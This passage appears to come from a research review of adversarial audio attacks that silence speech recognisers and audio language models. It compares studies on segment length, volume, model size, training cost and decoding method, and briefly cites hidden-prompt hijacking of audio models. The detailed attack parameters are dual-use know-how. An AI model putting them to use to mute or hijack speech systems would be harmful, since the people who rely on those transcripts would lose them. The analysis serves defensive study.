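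Recordings that Raina and colleagues' segments failed to mute still had many words missing from their transcripts, so a segment may also affect the output after the model has begun to write.

### What saliency measures

To find out which part of the audio the model was responding to, Raina and colleagues computed its saliency. For the adversarial segment, this is

s(a) = ‖∇ₐ P(ỹ₁ | a ⊕ x, y₀)‖₂,

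where ỹ₁ is the first token that the model actually writes. The gradient ∇ₐ lists how fast the token's probability changes with each sample of the segment, and the double bars combine these rates into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. The saliency of the speech is the same calculation with the samples of x. A high value means that small changes in that part of the audio would change the probability a great deal.

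These are the averages for the LibriSpeech test recordings:

| Model | Muted: segment | Muted: speech | Not muted: segment | Not muted: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 617 | 1.12 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| tiny | 835 | 4.80 | 101 | 192 |
| base.en | 3,527 | 6.05 | 343 | 91.8 |
| base | 4,946 | 13.9 | 483 | 509 |
| small.en | 4,339 | 26.6 | 727 | 375 |
| small | 3,502 | 23.1 | 447 | 356 |
| medium.en | 3,205 | 123 | 114 | 812 |
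| medium | 3,371 | 143 | 314 | 803 |

When muting succeeded, the segment's total saliency was far higher than that of the speech in all eight models, with a ratio of about 170 to 1 for the tiny model and 24 to 1 for the medium model. The difference is more striking because the segment has only about a tenth as many samples as an average recording, and extra samples can only add to the total.

Raina and colleagues also conclude that the speech is more salient than the adversarial segment when muting fails. The averages support this for tiny and the two medium models. For tiny.en and base, the speech and the segment are nearly equal in saliency, and for base.en, small.en and small, the segment remains more salient even though the model transcribed speech. The values also vary widely between recordings. For unmuted recordings with tiny, the speech has an average saliency of 192 and a standard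 deviation of 517.

Part of the gap in saliency between the segment and the speech may come from the segment's low volume. Whisper takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so adding a tiny amount of energy to a quiet sound changes the model's input more than adding it to a loud one. Measuring the saliency of random noise at the same volume would show how large this effect is, but Raina and colleagues do not report it. Volume cannot explain why the same segment scores 835 on muted recordings and 101 on the others. However, those two scores are hard to compare because they concern the end token in the muted recordings and some other token in the rest.

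A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current audio. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.70 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A segment that makes the model almost certain to stop can therefore have a lower saliency than one that barely succeeds, so saliency does not measure how much a segment contributed to the outcome.

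The gradient also doesn't show how the segment acts, because it combines two possible routes in one number. The decoder may be attending only to the encoder positions that correspond to the segment, as in Lu and colleagues' attention map. Alternatively, the segment may change how the encoder represents the speech itself, since every position in Whisper's encoder can draw on every other.

Glazer and colleagues did not study muting, but they used two methods that could separate the possible explanations for it. In patching, they ran the model on one recording and replaced all or part of a chosen component's output with its output for white noise. In ablation, they set the component's output to zero. If the text changes, the component has a causal role in producing it. They applied both methods to Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio, and found that a bias towards words that fit the context can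 arise in the encoder and override what the speaker said. The encoder is therefore a plausible place for a muting segment to act. One could test this by running the model on an attacked recording and replacing the encoder's output for the speech with its output from a run without the segment. If the transcript stayed empty, the encoder's output at the segment's own positions would be enough to stop the decoder.

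### Longer recordings are harder to silence

In all eight Whisper models, the recordings that escaped muting were longer on average than those that the segments muted. When transcribed without the attack, the muted recordings averaged 17 to 18 words, while those that escaped averaged between 31.4 words (small.en) and 78.5 words (tiny.en).

One likely reason is that longer recordings give the model more evidence for a first word, which competes with the effect of the adversarial segment. The 0.64-second segment fills 32 of the encoder's 1,500 positions. A typical six-second test recording fills about 300, and a 15-second recording, about the average length of those that escaped with medium, fills 750. The training set may also contribute. Its recordings average 6.7 seconds, so it probably includes few long ones, and each adds only one term to the sum of logarithms.

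Neither reason has direct experimental support. Long recordings may differ from short ones in other ways, such as the speaker or the book, and few recordings escaped the attack, about nine for tiny.en and 65 for medium. Cutting the same recordings to several lengths and attacking each version would isolate the effect of length. Lu and colleagues' attack on a transducer shows that longer speech isn't always harder to attack with a prepended sound, though their sound lasted four seconds and failed on more than half of the recordings of each kind.

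### Is the segment the sound of the end token?

Raina and colleagues describe the learned segment as an "acoustic realization" of the end token. On this description, the segment leads any good recogniser to produce the end token, which has no pronunciation, just as the sound of "hello" leads it to write that word. Ma and colleagues repeat the description for speech LLMs without testing it.

Raina and colleagues conclude in a later appendix, after comparing how the models represent their tokens internally, that the end token has no real sound and that the attack cannot find a genuine one. An earlier appendix calls the learned realization of the end token "genuine" because the segments kept working when time stamps were on and never triggered the speech detector. Those findings show that the effect is robust within one model. But a real sound for the end token should also work on other models,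 as the sound of "hello" does, and a segment learned on one Whisper model generally fails on the others.

Lu and colleagues' results also support this. When their target was a phrase, the learned sound contained noises that resembled it, so the optimiser had partly reproduced the phrase's pronunciation. The end token has no pronunciation to reproduce. Raina and colleagues' segments spread their energy fairly evenly over all frequencies and probably sound like static.

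Placing segments at different points in a recording also tests whether they act as the sound of the end token. A spoken word produces the same text wherever it occurs in a sentence, so if they did, a segment half a second into a recording should make the model write the first word or two and then stop. Wong and Shen inserted 0.4-second segments at eight positions, and seem to have trained a new segment for each. With tiny.en, a segment at the very start muted 99.5% of recordings. At half a second it muted 0.5%, and the transcripts were as long as usual. At 1.5 seconds it muted 91.2%, so the model also discarded the speech before it. With small.en, the muted share was 97.9% at the start, 8.2% at half a second, 66.5% at one second and 4.1% at 1.5 seconds. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and some of the low ones may reflect a failed search, but neither the full-length transcripts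 nor the empty ones look like the response to an end-token sound in mid-sentence.

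## Length and loudness of the sound, and size of the model

An attacker must choose the segment's length and maximum volume as well as its position. A 0.64-second segment silences every Whisper model that Raina and colleagues attacked, but one that long never silenced Qwen2-Audio, even with no limit on its volume. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since Qwen2-Audio has roughly ten times as many parameters as the largest of those Whisper models. But the two studies also used different volume limits, and the models differ in architecture and training data, so the effect of size is hard to judge without the results on length and loudness.

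### Seconds, samples and positions

Ma and colleagues trained segments of four lengths for each of their two speech LLMs, with no amplitude limit, and tested them on 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives the share of recordings muted under greedy search. For each length, it also gives the number of samples the optimiser has to learn and the number of input positions the segment occupies in the language model. The position counts are based on rates of 25 per second for Qwen2-Audio, from Chu and colleagues, and 10 per second for Granite-Speech, from Saon and colleagues.

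| Segment length | Learned samples | Positions, Qwen2-Audio | Muted, Qwen2-Audio | Positions, Granite-Speech | Muted, Granite-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 10,240 | 16 | 0.0% | about 6 | 0.1% |
| 1.6 s | 25,600 | 40 | 95.5% | 16 | 74.0% |
| 3.2 s | 51,200 | 80 | 100% | 32 | 98.5% |
| 6.4 s | 102,400 | 160 | 100% | 64 | 100% |

Granite-Speech is harder to silence than Qwen2-Audio when the segment's length is measured in seconds, but it looks easier when length is measured in positions. A segment that fills 16 positions muted 74.0% of recordings on Granite-Speech and none on Qwen2-Audio. Seconds matter to an attacker because they measure how long the noise plays. Positions may be the better unit for explaining why a segment works, since the language model receives the sound only in that form.

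Nobody has tested a length between 0.64 and 1.6 seconds, so the minimum length needed to make Qwen2-Audio produce no text could be anywhere in that range. The shortest segment still raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1% and shortened its average output from 17.6 words to 16.3. It raised Granite-Speech's error rate only from 3.5% to 5.3%.

The segments that work are long relative to the speech. The test recordings average about 6.5 seconds, so a 3.2-second segment makes them about half as long again. To stop a model from producing text for a live speaker, an attacker would have to play about three seconds of noise before the person spoke.

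Granite-Speech's encoder applies attention in four-second blocks, according to Saon and colleagues. A 3.2-second segment therefore shares the first block with only 0.8 seconds of speech, and it can influence later blocks only through the convolutions at the block boundaries. The segment still muted 98.5% of the recordings. If the version that Ma and colleagues attacked has the same blocks, the language model probably stops more because of the segment's own positions than because of changes in how the encoder represents the speech.

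### Longer speech against a fixed segment

With Whisper, the recordings that were not muted were longer than the rest, and the published figures imply the same for Granite-Speech. With the 3.2-second segment, 98.5% of Granite-Speech's outputs were empty and the word error rate was 96.0%. Every word in a muted recording counts as a deletion, so the muted recordings contain at most 96.0% of the words. The other 1.5% of recordings therefore contain at least 4.0% of the words, so their average length is at least 2.7 times the overall average.

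*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a study of sounds that cause transcription errors rather than silence, found a similar pattern with a two-second prefix, but only on one of its two test sets. On that set, the success rate fell from 91.2% on medium-length recordings to 74.9% on long ones, or from 89.7% to 63.1% when the prefix was trained on the other dataset. On the second test set, the success rate stayed between 95% and 98% at every length. According to the paper, the recogniser already got 26% of words wrong on that set, so extra context did little to help it recover.

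Part of the decline may come from the study's measure of success, the increase in word error rate. The same number of wrong words raises the rate less in a long recording than in a short one. Recording length does not affect the muted share in this way.

### Whisper at 0.64 seconds and below

Raina and colleagues kept the sound's length at 0.64 seconds and its amplitude limit at 0.02 for all eight Whisper models. They used beam search rather than greedy search. The number of training passes and the hours of training on an Nvidia A100 processor varied with model size.

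| Size | Parameters | Muted, English-only | Muted, multilingual | Training passes | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% | 40 | 0.45 |
| base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% | 40 | 0.92 |
| small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% | 120 | 2.6 |
| medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% | 160 | 8.4 |

The muted share does not fall steadily with model size. The English-only medium model was as easy to silence as the multilingual base model, which has a tenth as many parameters. All eight results are so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the models, and a one-point difference could come from the random starting values used in training.

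The similar results also came from unequal amounts of training. Raina and colleagues used four times as many training passes for the medium models as for the tiny ones, and had to use batches of four recordings instead of 16 to fit the medium models into memory. As a result, the medium segments went through 114,560 updates and the tiny ones through 7,160. With equal training, the attack might have worked much less well on the larger models.

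Models differ more when the segment is shorter. When Raina and colleagues reduced the length from 0.64 seconds, the muted share fell more for larger models than for smaller ones, and more for multilingual models than for English-only ones. They published these results as a graph. The only number they gave in the text is "16seconds", the length at which success came close to zero for every multilingual model. This must be a misprint, probably for 0.16 seconds, since the test only shortened the segment. A 0.16-second segment has 2,560 samples and fills eight of the encoder's 1,500 positions. Lowering the amplitude limit gave a similar ranking, though Raina and colleagues call that trend less clear.

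More training data has been suggested as the reason that larger models and multilingual models resist muting, but it could only explain the resistance of the multilingual ones. Radford and colleagues trained every size of model for the same number of updates, about a million with 256 segments each, to study scale. Multilingual models had 680,000 hours of training audio, including 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in other languages and 125,000 hours of speech paired with English translations, while a model that only transcribes English had about 438,000 hours. Multilingual models also start decoding from more tokens, which name the language and the task, and nobody has tested whether this makes them harder to mute.

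### Length, volume and position on two small models

Wong and Shen published the numbers behind their curves, which makes their tests the most detailed ones on length and volume. They used the English-only tiny and small models and recordings of TED talks. In the first test, all segments lasted 0.64 seconds and the amplitude limit varied:

| Amplitude limit | Muted, tiny.en | Muted, small.en |
|---|---|---|
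| 0.000625 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.00125 | 4.1% | 0% |
| 0.0025 | 74.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 97.8% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 100% | 100% |

Both models go from almost no muting to almost complete muting within a fourfold increase in amplitude. The limit of 0.02 that Raina and colleagues chose is about four times the amplitude needed to mute these two models.

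In the second test the limit was 0.005 and the length varied:

| Segment length | Muted, tiny.en | Muted, small.en |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 s | 21.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 s | 37.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.4 s | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.425 s | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| 0.45 s | 100% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 s | 100% | 73.7% |
| 0.64 s | 100% | 95.4% |
| 1 s | 100% | 100% |

The volume test fits the idea that a larger model is harder to silence. The length test fits it less well, because the 0.3- and 0.4-second segments worked better on small.en than on tiny.en, which has one-sixth as many parameters.

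Some of these figures reflect how well the search for a segment worked more than how vulnerable the model is. Any segment that respects a limit of 0.005 also respects a limit of 0.01, so raising the limit cannot make the best achievable segment weaker. Yet the result for small.en fell from 97.9% to 94.2% at the higher limit, which means the search missed a better segment. The same problem probably explains the drop to 73.7% at half a second. Wong and Shen stopped each training run after at most 45 minutes or 30 iterations, whereas Raina and colleagues trained for 2.6 hours on the small model with a faster processor. The weaker results for small.en may therefore be partly due to too little training.

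The tests also give different results for the same settings. For a 0.4-second segment on tiny.en, the length test gives 80.4% and the position test gives 99.5%, which is also the length test's result for 0.425 seconds, so Wong and Shen may have mixed up two settings. For small.en at 0.64 seconds, the length test's result of 95.4% matches the volume test's result at 0.02, not 0.005. The shape of the curves is credible, but a difference of 10 or even 20 points between neighbouring rows may not reflect a real effect.

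The same caution applies to small changes in position. With tiny.en, inserting the segment 0.01 seconds into the recording muted 63.9% of the test items, while inserting it 0.1 seconds in muted 84.0%. It would be strange if the shorter delay weakened the attack more. Across both models, delays of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds muted between 78% and 87% of the items, and a delay of 0.75 seconds muted 13.4% for tiny.en and 24.7% for small.en. Inserting the segment at the very start muted the most items in every case.

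Wong and Shen also argue that their partial-suppression objective, which rewards the end token at several early positions, allows quieter and shorter segments. The evidence for shorter segments is fairly good on tiny.en, where the partial objective muted 87.6% of recordings at 0.3 seconds, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary objective, though each figure seems to come from one run.

The case for quieter segments is weak. At an amplitude limit of 0.0025, partial suppression muted 43.2% of recordings and the ordinary objective muted 74.2%. Wong and Shen rely instead on the word error rate, which reached 97% at a limit of 0.00125. But the outputs at that setting were about nine-tenths of their normal length, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference text, fell only from about 0.65 to 0.56. If nearly every word were wrong, the score would be close to zero. A few recordings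 with very long, invented transcripts may have raised the average error rate, or the figure may be a mistake.

### Volume on Qwen2-Audio

The main results for the speech LLMs have no amplitude limit, so they are not directly comparable with Whisper's. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues repeated the Qwen2-Audio attack with two limits, using 3.2-second segments and beam search:

| Amplitude limit | Muted share | Average output length |
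|---|---|---|
| none | 99.9% | 0.0 words |
| 0.02 | 98.3% | 0.4 words |
| 0.005 | 97.2% | 0.6 words |

Limiting the volume cost the attack less than three points. They did not test limits on Granite-Speech, or on Qwen2-Audio with any other length.

A rough calculation shows that length and volume are not interchangeable. A segment of N samples with amplitude limit ε has a total energy of at most N·ε². This limit is 10,240 × 0.02², or about 4.1, for the 0.64-second Whisper segments, and 51,200 × 0.005², or about 1.3, for the quietest Qwen2-Audio segment. The Qwen2-Audio segment silenced the model on 97.2% of recordings with less than a third of the energy allowed on Whisper. A 0.64-second segment silenced Qwen2-Audio on none, even with no limit on its energy, so the model needed a longer segment.

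In Wong and Shen's results for Whisper, a longer, quieter segment also muted more recordings than a shorter, louder one, even though its maximum energy was lower. The 0.64-second segment, with an amplitude limit of 0.0025 and a maximum energy of 0.064, muted 74.2% of recordings on tiny.en and 9.4% on small.en. The 0.2-second segment, with a limit of 0.005 and a maximum energy of 0.08, muted 21.6% and 4.0%.

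Whisper takes the logarithm of its spectrogram, which probably explains why making the adversarial segment quieter weakens the attack less than shortening it. Dividing the amplitude by four lowers the logarithm of the energy by the same amount in every frequency band, so the pattern stays intact until background noise masks it. Shortening the segment removes columns of the spectrogram.

Volume matters more for goals other than muting. A limit of 0.02 is enough to mute Whisper medium on 97.8% of English recordings. At the same limit, Raina and Gales used a 0.64-second segment to make the model translate French speech, and it worked on fewer than half of the recordings. Their strongest attack used both a higher limit and a longer segment, so its near-complete success cannot be attributed to either change alone.

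The amplitude limit for that attack was 2.0, twice full volume. An ordinary 16-bit sound file can't hold samples above full volume, so saving a louder segment would clip it unless the attacker turned the whole recording down first. Clipping could also affect Ma and colleagues' segments, which had no amplitude limit and whose peak amplitude they don't report.

Volume also matters for selective muting, in which the segment should silence only recordings with a given attribute. Ma and colleagues trained such segments for Qwen2-Audio with and without a limit of 0.02. The table gives the share of target recordings that each segment muted.

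| To be silenced | To be transcribed | No limit | Limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 21.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 32.5% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 63.7% |

The loudness limit greatly weakened the attack when the attribute was the language, but had little effect when it was the speaker's gender. A quiet segment can evidently make Qwen2-Audio produce no text for any speech, but is less effective at stopping it for English while letting it continue for Chinese. The limit also made little difference when the segment redirected Qwen2-Audio from French translation to English transcription, with a word error rate of 7.9%, compared with 7.2% without the limit.

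### "Imperceptible" without a listening test

Raina and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Wong and Shen all describe their segments as imperceptible or aim to make them so, but none report a listening test. Ma and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the amplitude limit keeps the sound "effectively undetectable to human listeners". Their evidence is a set of spectrograms on which the limited segment looks sparse and faint.

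An amplitude of 0.02 is 34 decibels below full volume, and 0.005 is 46 decibels below. Whether a person can hear such a sound depends on the playback volume and the noise in the room. A prepended segment is easier to hear than noise mixed into speech, because it plays on its own, with no speech to cover it. Raina and colleagues expect their segment to sound like static. In their spectrograms, it stays below about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, while speech ranges from 1 to more than 3.5, so the loudest parts of the segment are stronger than the quietest parts of the speech.

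The claim that the sound does not arouse suspicion is easier to defend. Many recordings begin with a moment of hiss, so a listener may ignore 0.64 seconds of it, but three seconds are harder to overlook. Researchers could test this by playing people recordings with and without the segment and asking them first whether they hear a difference, and then whether anything seems wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, hid their adversarial sound by shaping it like the natural reverberation of a room and mixing it into the audio, which avoids an isolated burst of noise. Their goal was to make models follow hidden instructions. A muting attack could use the same technique if the attacker can edit the recording, but not if the sound has to be played before live speech.

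### What a segment costs to train

Training a segment takes little compute. The Whisper segment that took longest to train needed 8.4 hours on one A100. Ma and colleagues needed about 23 hours on the same type of processor to mute a speech LLM. Because the segment is universal, the attacker has to train it only once for each model.

The time per pass over the 2,864 training recordings rises with model size. A pass took about 40 seconds with tiny, a little over three minutes with medium and about 17 minutes with the speech LLM. Base took slightly longer per pass than small, which is a larger model, perhaps because the total for base includes the repeated run it required. Selective muting took Ma and colleagues 31 hours for gender and 23 hours for language, with fewer passes.

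These figures leave out failed attempts and the search for good settings. Even if including those doubled or tripled the total, anyone who can rent a suitable processor for a few days could still carry out the attack.

### Do larger models need longer sounds?

Ma and colleagues say that their models are nine times larger than Whisper medium "and thus require longer adversarial segments". The size ratio is about right, since Qwen2-Audio, with the 8.2 billion parameters that Chu and colleagues report, is nearly 11 times as large. But the comparison doesn't show that size is why the models need longer segments, because they differ from Whisper medium in too many other ways.

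The data do not explain the gap between the studies' results, because both used the same parts of LibriSpeech for training and testing. The difference in volume limits makes the gap more striking, since the 0.64-second segment failed on Qwen2-Audio even with no limit on its volume. The decoding method does not explain the gap either, because that segment never muted the model with greedy search or beam search.

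Whisper and the speech LLMs differ in more than size. Whisper's decoder reads the encoder's output at every step through a dedicated attention mechanism, whereas a speech LLM receives the audio as part of its prompt. The speech LLMs were also trained on different recordings, in a different mix of languages, and started from language models trained on text. Whisper's training included audio without speech, but a model trained to follow instructions probably had few training examples in which the right answer was no answer. This could make an immediate end token harder to provoke at any size.

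Size alone also does not explain the difference between the two speech LLMs. Both have about eight billion parameters, but a 1.6-second segment muted 95.5% of recordings on Qwen2-Audio and 74.0% on Granite-Speech. Any effect of size seems weak. Muting 95% of recordings took a segment of somewhat more than 0.4 seconds on Tiny.en and at most 1.6 seconds on Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2-Audio therefore needed a segment at most four times as long, although it has 210 times as many parameters, but the amplitude limits differed.

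The best evidence that model size matters comes from the Whisper family, where shortening the segment weakened Raina and colleagues' attack more on larger models. The cause is uncertain. Radford and colleagues made the encoder and decoder wider and deeper together, so comparing Whisper models can't show whether the encoder's size or the decoder's matters. Larger models may also need a longer search for an effective segment, and Raina and colleagues do not say how many random starts they tried for each of the shorter lengths.

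Neither Raina and colleagues nor Wong and Shen attacked Whisper large, which has 1.55 billion parameters, twice as many as medium. A muting test on it would help, especially on large-v3, because Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from that version's weights. If a 0.64-second sound were enough to mute large-v3, Qwen2-Audio's resistance would probably come from the language model or from later training. If it were not enough, the encoder might be the cause.

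The two sizes of Granite-Speech 3.3 would allow a cleaner comparison. Saon and colleagues built them on language models with two billion and eight billion parameters, using the same speech encoder, type of connecting module and training data. Both recognise speech well, with word error rates of 3.4% and 3.0% on the harder LibriSpeech test set. For each model, one would train segments of perhaps eight lengths between 0.64 and 3.2 seconds, with the same amplitude limit, several random starts and enough passes for the results to stop improving. One would then compare the shortest length that mutes 95% of recordings on each model.

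If the larger model clearly took a longer sound to silence, the most likely reason would be the size of its language model. Saon and colleagues also trained a version on the older Granite 3.2 language model, which also has eight billion parameters. Testing that version too would show how much the required length varies between models of equal size. A difference between the two sizes would have to exceed that variation to be evidence that size matters.

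No published muting test appears to cover a speech LLM newer than Granite-Speech 3.2 (2025). Researchers have attacked newer models for other purposes. Cheng and colleagues, for example, attacked LFM2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat to make their outputs longer.

Chen and colleagues took control of all 13 models they tried, from small ones such as Gemma-3n and Voxtral-Mini to larger ones such as Kimi-Audio. In conversations not used for training, their average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. They also found that the adversarial sound and the rest of the input compete for the model's attention, which may be why long recordings are harder to mute. Newer models are vulnerable to sounds learned with white-box access, but it is unknown how long a sound would have to be to silence them.

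## How the choice of decoding changes the result

The length a muting sound needs also depends on the decoding method, which is how the software turns the model's probabilities into text. On Granite-Speech, the 3.2-second segment that Ma and colleagues trained muted 98.5% of recordings with greedy search and 46.0% with beam search, with no other difference between the two tests.

### One set of probabilities, several outputs

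Suppose that a model under attack assigns a probability of 0.70 to the end token at the first position and 0.20 to the correct first word. If the decoder selects that word, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the next 19 tokens of the correct transcript, the last of which is the end token. These probabilities can lead to an empty output or a full transcript, depending on the decoding method.

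Greedy search takes the most probable token, so it stops at once when the end token ranks first. A probability of 0.30 would be enough if no other token had more. Greedy search does not compute how probable the rest of the transcript would have been.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so if the end token has a probability of 0.70 at the first position, the model returns nothing 70% of the time. Each run is a new draw, so the probability that at least one of ten independent runs produces text is 1 − 0.70¹⁰, or about 97%. Over many recordings, the expected muted share is the average probability of the end token at the first position.

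Most software lets the user adjust the randomness with a temperature T, which changes each probability p(y) to

p(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If five other tokens have 0.02 each, the end token's 0.70 becomes 0.92 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.59 at 1.3. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy search. Discarding unlikely tokens before the draw also helps the attacker when the end token is in front. If the software keeps only the two most probable tokens, the end token's share rises to 0.70/0.90, or 78%.

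Beam search keeps several partial outputs, often five. At each step it extends all of them, keeps the extensions with the highest total log-probability and sets aside any that have reached the end token. The empty output finishes at the first step, but the search can continue with the others and compare the finished outputs later. In the example, the totals are:

- empty output: ln 0.70 = −0.36
- transcript: ln 0.20 + 19 · ln 0.95 = −2.58

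The empty output scores much higher than the alternatives. Each additional token lowers the total score, so plain beam search favours short outputs. It would return nothing here even if the end token had a probability of only 0.08, although greedy search would then output the first word.

Length normalisation corrects this bias by dividing the total log-probability by nᵅ, where n is the number of tokens and α is a setting often called the length penalty. With α = 1, the score is the average log-probability per token. The empty output has only the end token, so its score stays at −0.36. The transcript has 20 tokens and scores higher, at −2.58/20 = −0.13, because its improbable first word is now only one of 20 terms in the average. With any α below about 0.66, the empty output would still score higher.

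| Decoding method | Output in the example | End-token probability needed for an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | empty | higher than any other token's |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | empty in 70% of runs | no threshold |
| Beam search, no normalisation | empty | about 0.08 |
| Beam search, divided by length | transcript | about 0.88 |

The last figure is e^(−0.13), which assumes that the first word's probability stays at 0.20. In a real model, the end token can gain probability only if other tokens lose it. If the first word always gets two-thirds of the remaining probability, the threshold is about 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.70 for a transcript of five tokens and 0.91 for one of 60. Longer speech is therefore harder to silence with length-normalised beam search, even if the segment has the same effect on the first step.

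### Greedy and beam search on the speech LLMs

Ma and colleagues compared greedy search with beam search (beam size 5) on the LibriSpeech test recordings, without sampling. The table shows the share of recordings muted for both models and the word error rate for Granite-Speech.

| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam | Granite-Speech error rate, greedy | Granite-Speech error rate, beam |
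|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% | 96.0% | 58.4% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% | 99.9% | 74.6% |

With the 3.2-second segment, greedy search muted Granite-Speech on at least 52.5% of the recordings where beam search did not. On each of these, the end token was the most probable first token, but its probability was too low for the empty output to score highest in beam search's final comparison. Doubling the segment to 6.4 seconds raised the beam result by 35 percentage points but barely changed the greedy result, which was already close to 100%. The beam result therefore reflects differences in the end token's probability that don't show up in the greedy result.

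Beam search sometimes prevented muting without recovering the speech. With the 1.6-second segment, it left far fewer of Granite-Speech's outputs empty, but the word error rate stayed at about 69% because wrong text, including some repeated phrases, replaced the missing text.

With longer segments, the outputs that contain text are also longer, averaging about 21 words at 1.6 seconds, 30 at 3.2 seconds and 41 at 6.4 seconds. Repetition explains only part of this, because at 6.4 seconds the recordings that were not muted were themselves longer than average. An error rate as low as 74.6% is possible there only if they averaged at least 32 words, compared with about 18 for the whole test set. This is because every word of a muted recording counts as a deletion, and an output longer than its reference adds at least the surplus as insertions. The threshold calculation also predicts that longer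 recordings are harder to mute, since longer transcripts require a more probable end token.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap between greedy and beam search on Granite-Speech to the default length penalty of 1.0, which favours longer outputs, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. But the penalty doesn't explain why Qwen2-Audio behaved so differently, if the same penalty applied to both models. Either the segment gave Qwen2-Audio's end token a higher probability, or Granite-Speech assigned higher probabilities to its transcripts, which would raise the threshold its end token had to reach. Granite-Speech does recognise this speech better than Qwen2-Audio without an attack, with an error rate of 3.3% against 5.2%, but accuracy is only a rough guide to the probability a model assigns to its own text.

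Qwen2-Audio also seems to favour longer output when there is no attack. Its output averaged 17.6 words with greedy search and 23.8 with beam search, yet the word error rate fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. Six extra words per recording should have raised the error rate by more than 30 points, so they are probably stock opening phrases, which Ma and colleagues remove before scoring but may have left in this count. In their gender experiment, beam search on the same recordings averaged 16.5 words for men and 19.1 for women, which is consistent with a count that excludes these phrases. An opening phrase adds several predictable tokens, which raises the average log-probability per token, and length normalisation favours such output.

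Ma and colleagues did not vary the length penalty by itself, so their comparison changes both the number of beams and the scoring rule. A simple test that could prove them wrong would be to run beam search with the penalty set to zero. No transcript can be more probable than its own first token, so if the end token is the most probable first token, the empty output has the highest total score and beam search without normalisation must return it. The 3.2-second segment should then mute Granite-Speech on at least 98.5% of recordings, as it did with greedy search. If the muted share stayed near 46%, something other than the penalty would have to be responsible.

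### Beam search in Whisper's own software

Whisper's results look different at first, because its adversarial segments muted more than 97% of recordings even with beam search on. Raina and colleagues used a beam size of 5, the default for the command-line program in the Whisper package, although their definition of the muted share describes greedy search. In a copy of the code hosted by My Interview Practice, the package's Python function sets no beam size and so uses greedy search.

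A second file from the same host, containing My Interview Practice's copy of the decoding code, shows how Whisper compares finished outputs. By default, it divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens, counting time stamps but not the end token. With time stamps on, an empty transcript has only an opening time stamp and the end token, so its length is 1. The example transcript has a time stamp and 19 text tokens, so its length is 20. If the time stamp's probability is close to 1, the scores stay at −0.36 for the empty output and −0.13 for the transcript, and the transcript again scores higher. A less probable time stamp lowers the empty output's score more. At a probability of 0.90, the empty output's score falls by 0.11 and the transcript's by only 0.005.

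A user can replace this rule with one that divides by ((5 + n)/6)ᵅ, for a chosen α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the empty output still scores −0.36, but the transcript's score is divided by only 25/6, which gives −0.62, so the empty output ranks higher. A length penalty of 1 can therefore have opposite effects in two programs, and a muting study needs to report the formula as well as the number.

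If Whisper normalises scores by length, the adversarial segments could have succeeded by making the end token almost certain. The code also allows a second explanation, that the search may have stopped before any candidate contained text. Whisper's beam search ends once it has five finished outputs. With time stamps on, its five candidates after the first step differ only in the opening time stamp, such as 0.00 or 0.02 seconds. If the end token is likely after each one, all five can finish at the next step, leaving only empty outputs to compare.

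Suppose the five time stamps have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. After each of them, the end token has a probability of 0.70, the first word 0.20 and every other token at most 0.02. The five empty outputs then have probabilities from 0.42 down to 0.028. The most probable continuation with a word has 0.12, but the second has only 0.020, so all five empty outputs enter the list of finished outputs before the search has collected the five unfinished candidates it needs to continue. Whisper therefore returns no text, although the transcript would have scored higher with length normalisation.

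If the model instead gives a single time stamp a probability of 0.98, several different words after that time stamp can outrank the empty outputs that start with the other four time stamps. One empty output finishes, but the search continues and picks the transcript once it is complete. Raina and colleagues report that the first token is always the time stamp 0.0, but they don't give its probability or the end token's, so their shares of muted samples can't show which explanation is right.

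Length normalisation may also partly explain why the recordings Whisper still transcribed were longer than those for which it produced no text. When the search does not stop early, the end token needs a higher probability to beat a long transcript than a short one. Decoding the same segments with greedy search would show how much of the pattern remains.

### When the software allows an empty output

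All of this assumes that the software lets the model select the end token before any word. By default, the copy of Whisper's decoding code from My Interview Practice forbids both a blank and the end token at the first position after the starting tokens. What this prevents depends on the time stamps:

- With time stamps off, the first position has to hold text. The shortest possible output is one text token followed by the end token.
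- With time stamps on, the first position has to hold a time stamp of at most 1.0 second. The second position cannot hold another time stamp, but it can hold the end token, because the ban covers only the first. The transcript can therefore be empty.

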